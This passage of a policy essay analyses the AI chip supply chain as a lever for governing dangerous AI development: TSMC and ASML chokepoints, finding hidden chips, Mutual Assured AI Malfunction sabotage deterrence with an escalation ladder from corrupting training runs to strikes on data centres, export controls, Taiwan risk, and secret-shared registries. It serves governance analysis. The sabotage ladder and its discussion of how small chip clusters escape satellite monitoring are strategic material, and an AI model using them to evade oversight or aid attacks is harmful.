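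The loss of TSMC would halt most AI chip production without any agreement. Inspectors could then concentrate on finding hidden chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the hardest part of inspection. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million with no known owner.

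Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is so large. A building with 1,000 H100s needs only the sort of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The draft treaty to prevent premature superintelligence would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. That is hundreds of times smaller than the clusters inspectors could expect to find from space, so they could monitor such groups only by tracking the chips from the factory.

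A halt that relies on chokepoints is vulnerable to changes in the supply chain after a disruption. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years, but the loss of TSMC could disperse it, and a treaty would have to cover the replacement factories before they opened. They also do not explain how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

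### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. Each state would expect this and hold back.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states are already in this position, because data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders or hackers could still damage it. They want both sides to know the order in which attacks would escalate: spying, covert sabotage such as corrupting a training run, open cyberattacks on cooling or power, strikes on data centres, and then wider hostilities.

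The threat of sabotage doesn't depend on a supplier's cooperation or on new chips, and a chip shortage would make sabotage more damaging. Suppose an attack destroyed 5 percent of the world's AI chips. At present, about three weeks of sales would replace them. At a fifth of the current sales rate, it would take more than three months, and if sales stopped, the loss would be permanent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether states could keep sabotaging a rival that repeatedly rebuilt. During a shortage they might not have to, but a rival that couldn't replace its chips would have a stronger reason to retaliate.

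Damage to a chip factory could also be mistaken for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues list tampering with chip factories as a possible form of covert sabotage. If a fire broke out at TSMC during a tense period, American officials might wonder whether China had started it, and they would have to decide how to respond long before investigators found the cause.

The main objections come from *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. The paper also argues that the threat would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a state has to watch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that states need red lines that others can monitor.

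Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction would go to war with a nuclear power over what looks like a harmless computing project. But they think a state might take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. So the threat might deter nobody early in a project, when sabotage would be safest, and become believable only when both sides were already frightened.

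### A toy model of resilience and control

More suppliers would make AI developers less likely to lose all their chips, but would also give a buyer more places to go after a refusal. The following model uses invented probabilities to show this conflict. Each supplier, independently of the others, fails in a given year with probability 0.05 and cooperates with a safety rule with probability 0.9.

With n suppliers, the probability that at least one still supplies chips is 1 − 0.05ⁿ, and the probability that all of them cooperate is 0.9ⁿ. The rule works only if all of them cooperate, because a buyer refused by one could otherwise turn to another.

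| Suppliers | At least one still supplies | All cooperate | Both | Both, if one government decides for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.81 | 0.808 | 0.898 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.729 | 0.900 |

If suppliers decide independently, a planner who wants both chips and control does best with one supplier. Going from one supplier to three nearly eliminates the chance of losing all supply, but raises the chance that at least one refuses to cooperate from 10 to 27 percent.

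Adding suppliers helps much less when a single event can stop them all, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose each supplier has a 0.05 chance of failing, and 0.02 of that comes from one such event, like a blockade. The chance that at least one can still supply is then 0.979 with two suppliers and 0.980 with three. Adding more factories on the same island can't raise it above 0.98.

The loss of control is smaller if one government has authority over all the suppliers. Their cooperation then depends on a single decision, so the probability that they all cooperate stays at 0.9. Several factories in different regions of one country would therefore do well by both measures, as the last column shows. Companies might still break the law, so the real figure would fall a little with each new supplier. The government also becomes a common cause of failure. If ten companies had been following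 the United States' 2025 framework when it was rescinded, the rules would have ended for all of them at once.

The model counts one refusal as total failure, which is too strict for some plans. Huawei doesn't follow American export rules, but it recently supplied only about 3 percent of the world's new AI computing power. Its refusal therefore does limited harm to a rule meant to slow China down. A similar exception would do much more harm to a treaty that banned even small secret projects.

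### Whether using a chokepoint wears it out

American export controls are the best test so far. Nvidia's chief executive says the company had about 95 percent of China's AI chip market before the controls. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share was about 40 percent in 2025 and would fall to around 8 percent in 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50 percent (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). President Trump had by then agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China, but the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy domestic ones.

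Huawei's success at home doesn't mean it can match Nvidia's output. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* cites estimates that Chinese companies' AI chip capacity equalled 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would equal only 2.2 percent in 2027. Chinese capacity could still grow rapidly while falling further behind Nvidia's. If Nvidia's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, these estimates would imply that Chinese capacity grew 2.6-fold over the two years.

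China's factories also lag in quality, although the evidence comes from phones. Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, reports an analysis in which the Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip made in China when it appeared in late 2025, performed much like a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Chinese companies are trying to build their own immersion lithography machines, which would remove one of the controls on their factories.

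Export controls still limit how much computing power China can add, but they have reduced American influence over the chips that Chinese companies buy. If Nvidia had 8 percent of the Chinese market, a monitoring feature in every new Nvidia chip would miss the other 92 percent. A verified halt would need the Chinese government to impose the same requirement on Huawei. Judging by their history, export controls are unlikely to deny access permanently, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. A delay of several years could still be valuable if governments used it to agree on limits.

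Controls can also weaken for reasons unrelated to chip factories. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers responded to expensive and uncertain chip supplies by building models that need less computing power. Anyone can copy a more efficient method once its inventors publish it. A control that pushes developers to find such methods may therefore reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, which would make dangerous projects smaller and harder for inspectors to find. It is uncertain how much of this progress the controls caused, since every developer wants to save money.

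China now uses chokepoints of its own. It restricted exports of certain rare earths in April 2025 and widened the restrictions that October. It suspended some of these controls after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, and on November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) adds that the suspension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, and that the two governments are negotiating a broader trade deal.

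This matters to safety plans because an American government that needed rare earths might give up chip controls to get them. China's position may also weaken with use. Akimitsu found that, for every mineral with reported reserves, concentration is lowest in reserves and highest in refining. Other countries could therefore reduce their dependence on China by building refineries, and each Chinese threat gives them more reason to pay for them. ASML's position also comes from industrial capacity rather than mineral deposits, but its machines are much harder to copy than a refinery.

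### Whether it invites an attack

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that export controls are weakening the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. For years, many people thought the industry deterred an attack because a war would deprive China of chips as well as everyone else. But China can no longer buy the best Taiwanese chips, so it would now lose much less if the factories stopped than American developers, whose lead depends on those chips. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage, they might see an attack as a way to take Taiwan and slow American AI at the same time.

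Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. After that, cutting off Taiwan's chips would achieve less, so a Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI would have reason to act sooner. They acknowledge that Taiwan is above all a political question for China, that China's economy is fragile, that its army may not be ready, and that its leaders may think talk of human-level AI is overblown.

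Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, from early 2025, describes a similar problem and proposes a drastic solution. The United States would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei manufacture at TSMC, so that China would again depend on Taiwan. It would also close the loopholes in its ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China, so that Chinese factories couldn't provide an alternative. Meanwhile, it would subsidise American factories, including Intel's, until it relied less on Taiwan. The essay concedes that this would "unleash China in terms of AI" and that parts of the plan are dangerous.

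Later events suggest that chip sales alone would not restore China's dependence. The Chinese government favoured domestic chips even after Trump allowed H200 sales, perhaps because it didn't want to risk losing its supply again. This is evidence about only part of Stratechery's plan, which also includes letting Huawei use TSMC's factories and banning more equipment sales to China. But the equipment ban would give China another reason to develop its own machines, a drawback the essay accepts.

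The plan would also give up much of what safety proposals hope to get from the supply chain. China would have far more computing power, and the United States could no longer slow a Chinese project by withholding chips. In return, more of China's chips would come from a company that could build in location checks. This exchange might make sense as part of a treaty, but the Chinese government would have to accept American monitoring, and its objections to chip tracking so far suggest that it wouldn't.

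An attack on Taiwan would leave American developers with their much larger stock of chips, and China would probably need years to catch up, which counts against the claim that an attack would level the field. An attack motivated only by AI would therefore be a very poor bet. The danger is greater if Chinese leaders already want to take Taiwan and the prospect of slowing American AI convinces them to act. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

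### Factories and stockpiles

Building factories in several allied countries would directly address the danger of a blockade, but it is expensive and slow. TSMC has committed more than $100 billion to factories, packaging plants and a research centre in the United States alone. According to Stratechery, Taiwan's government regards TSMC as a guarantee of American protection and forbids it to export its most advanced processes, so Taiwan would have to give up some of its security. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also think an attack would be most tempting during the years of construction.

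If more countries hosted foundries, more governments could refuse to enforce a safety rule. Hendrycks and colleagues face this problem because they urge nations to build their own chip factories but also want strict tracking to keep chips away from terrorists. A partial solution is to have several foundries but apply the rules one step earlier, at ASML. All the foundries would need its machines, so ASML and the governments with power over it could make monitoring a condition of supply. If ASML failed, the foundries could keep making chips for a time on the machines already installed. But the rules would depend even more on one Dutch company.

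Stockpiles of finished chips lose their value quickly. A reserve the size of one month's world sales would now equal about 8 percent of the installed stock. If the installed stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, the same reserve will equal about 3 percent of it. A government could keep the reserve up to date by selling old chips and buying new ones, but this would take scarce chips from other customers. A rival might also suspect that a large reserve was for a secret AI project.

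A more sensible stockpile would contain spare parts for lithography machines, cheap materials such as gallium, and a modest number of chips for inspectors and safety researchers. None of these would help a developer much in a race.

### Records, inspections and rules for a crisis

Keeping a second copy of a chip registry in another country would cost little compared with building a factory. The copy should include production totals, sales records and the list of genuine chip keys. But each extra copy makes a leak more likely, and a state planning sabotage could use the registry as a list of targets because it shows where every large group of AI chips is. If three custodians each hold a full copy and each independently keeps it secret with probability 0.9, the chance that none of them leaks it is only 0.73.

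Secret sharing can avoid this conflict for information, though not for factories. Engineers can encrypt the registry and split the key into three parts, any two of which will unlock it. Suppose each custodian is available with probability 0.95 and keeps its part secret with probability 0.9, independently of the others. At least two are available with probability 0.993, and fewer than two leak with probability 0.972. Both probabilities are higher than those for a single custodian.

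The same method could make licensed chips less fragile. Each chip would accept a licence signed by any two of three authorities, so the world's data centres could keep running if one company collapsed, and one corrupt authority couldn't license a forbidden project. The authorities would have to be in different countries and use separate systems, since a single hacking campaign could otherwise compromise all three.

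Oversight at data centres is the remedy that depends least on chip suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts. Visiting 1,325 sites four times a year would take 5,300 inspections, or about 15 a day. Including every data centre above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, could mean 30,000 sites and 120,000 inspections a year. Governments could afford to inspect the large sites but would need chip tracking, informants or luck to find the small ones. Companies would also worry about inspectors learning their secrets.

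With crisis rules, governments could settle some decisions before anyone had an urgent reason to cheat. They could agree that monitoring requirements stay in force during a shortage, that inspectors get a fixed share of new chips, and that the authorities in a second country take over a registry if the first can't run it. They could also agree to investigate damage to a chip factory jointly before treating it as sabotage. These rules would take little effort to write, but a government might lose its lead by keeping them. The suspensions of China's mineral controls, renewed for two months at a time, suggest that the two countries currently make only short commitments to each other.

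A rule that automatically paused AI development whenever Taiwan's chip supply stopped would be dangerous. China could halt American AI projects by blockading the island, which would strengthen the incentive Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe. An automatic pause would be safer if it applied only to natural disasters and accidents. After an attack, governments would have to negotiate a pause separately, so that the attacker couldn't count on getting one.
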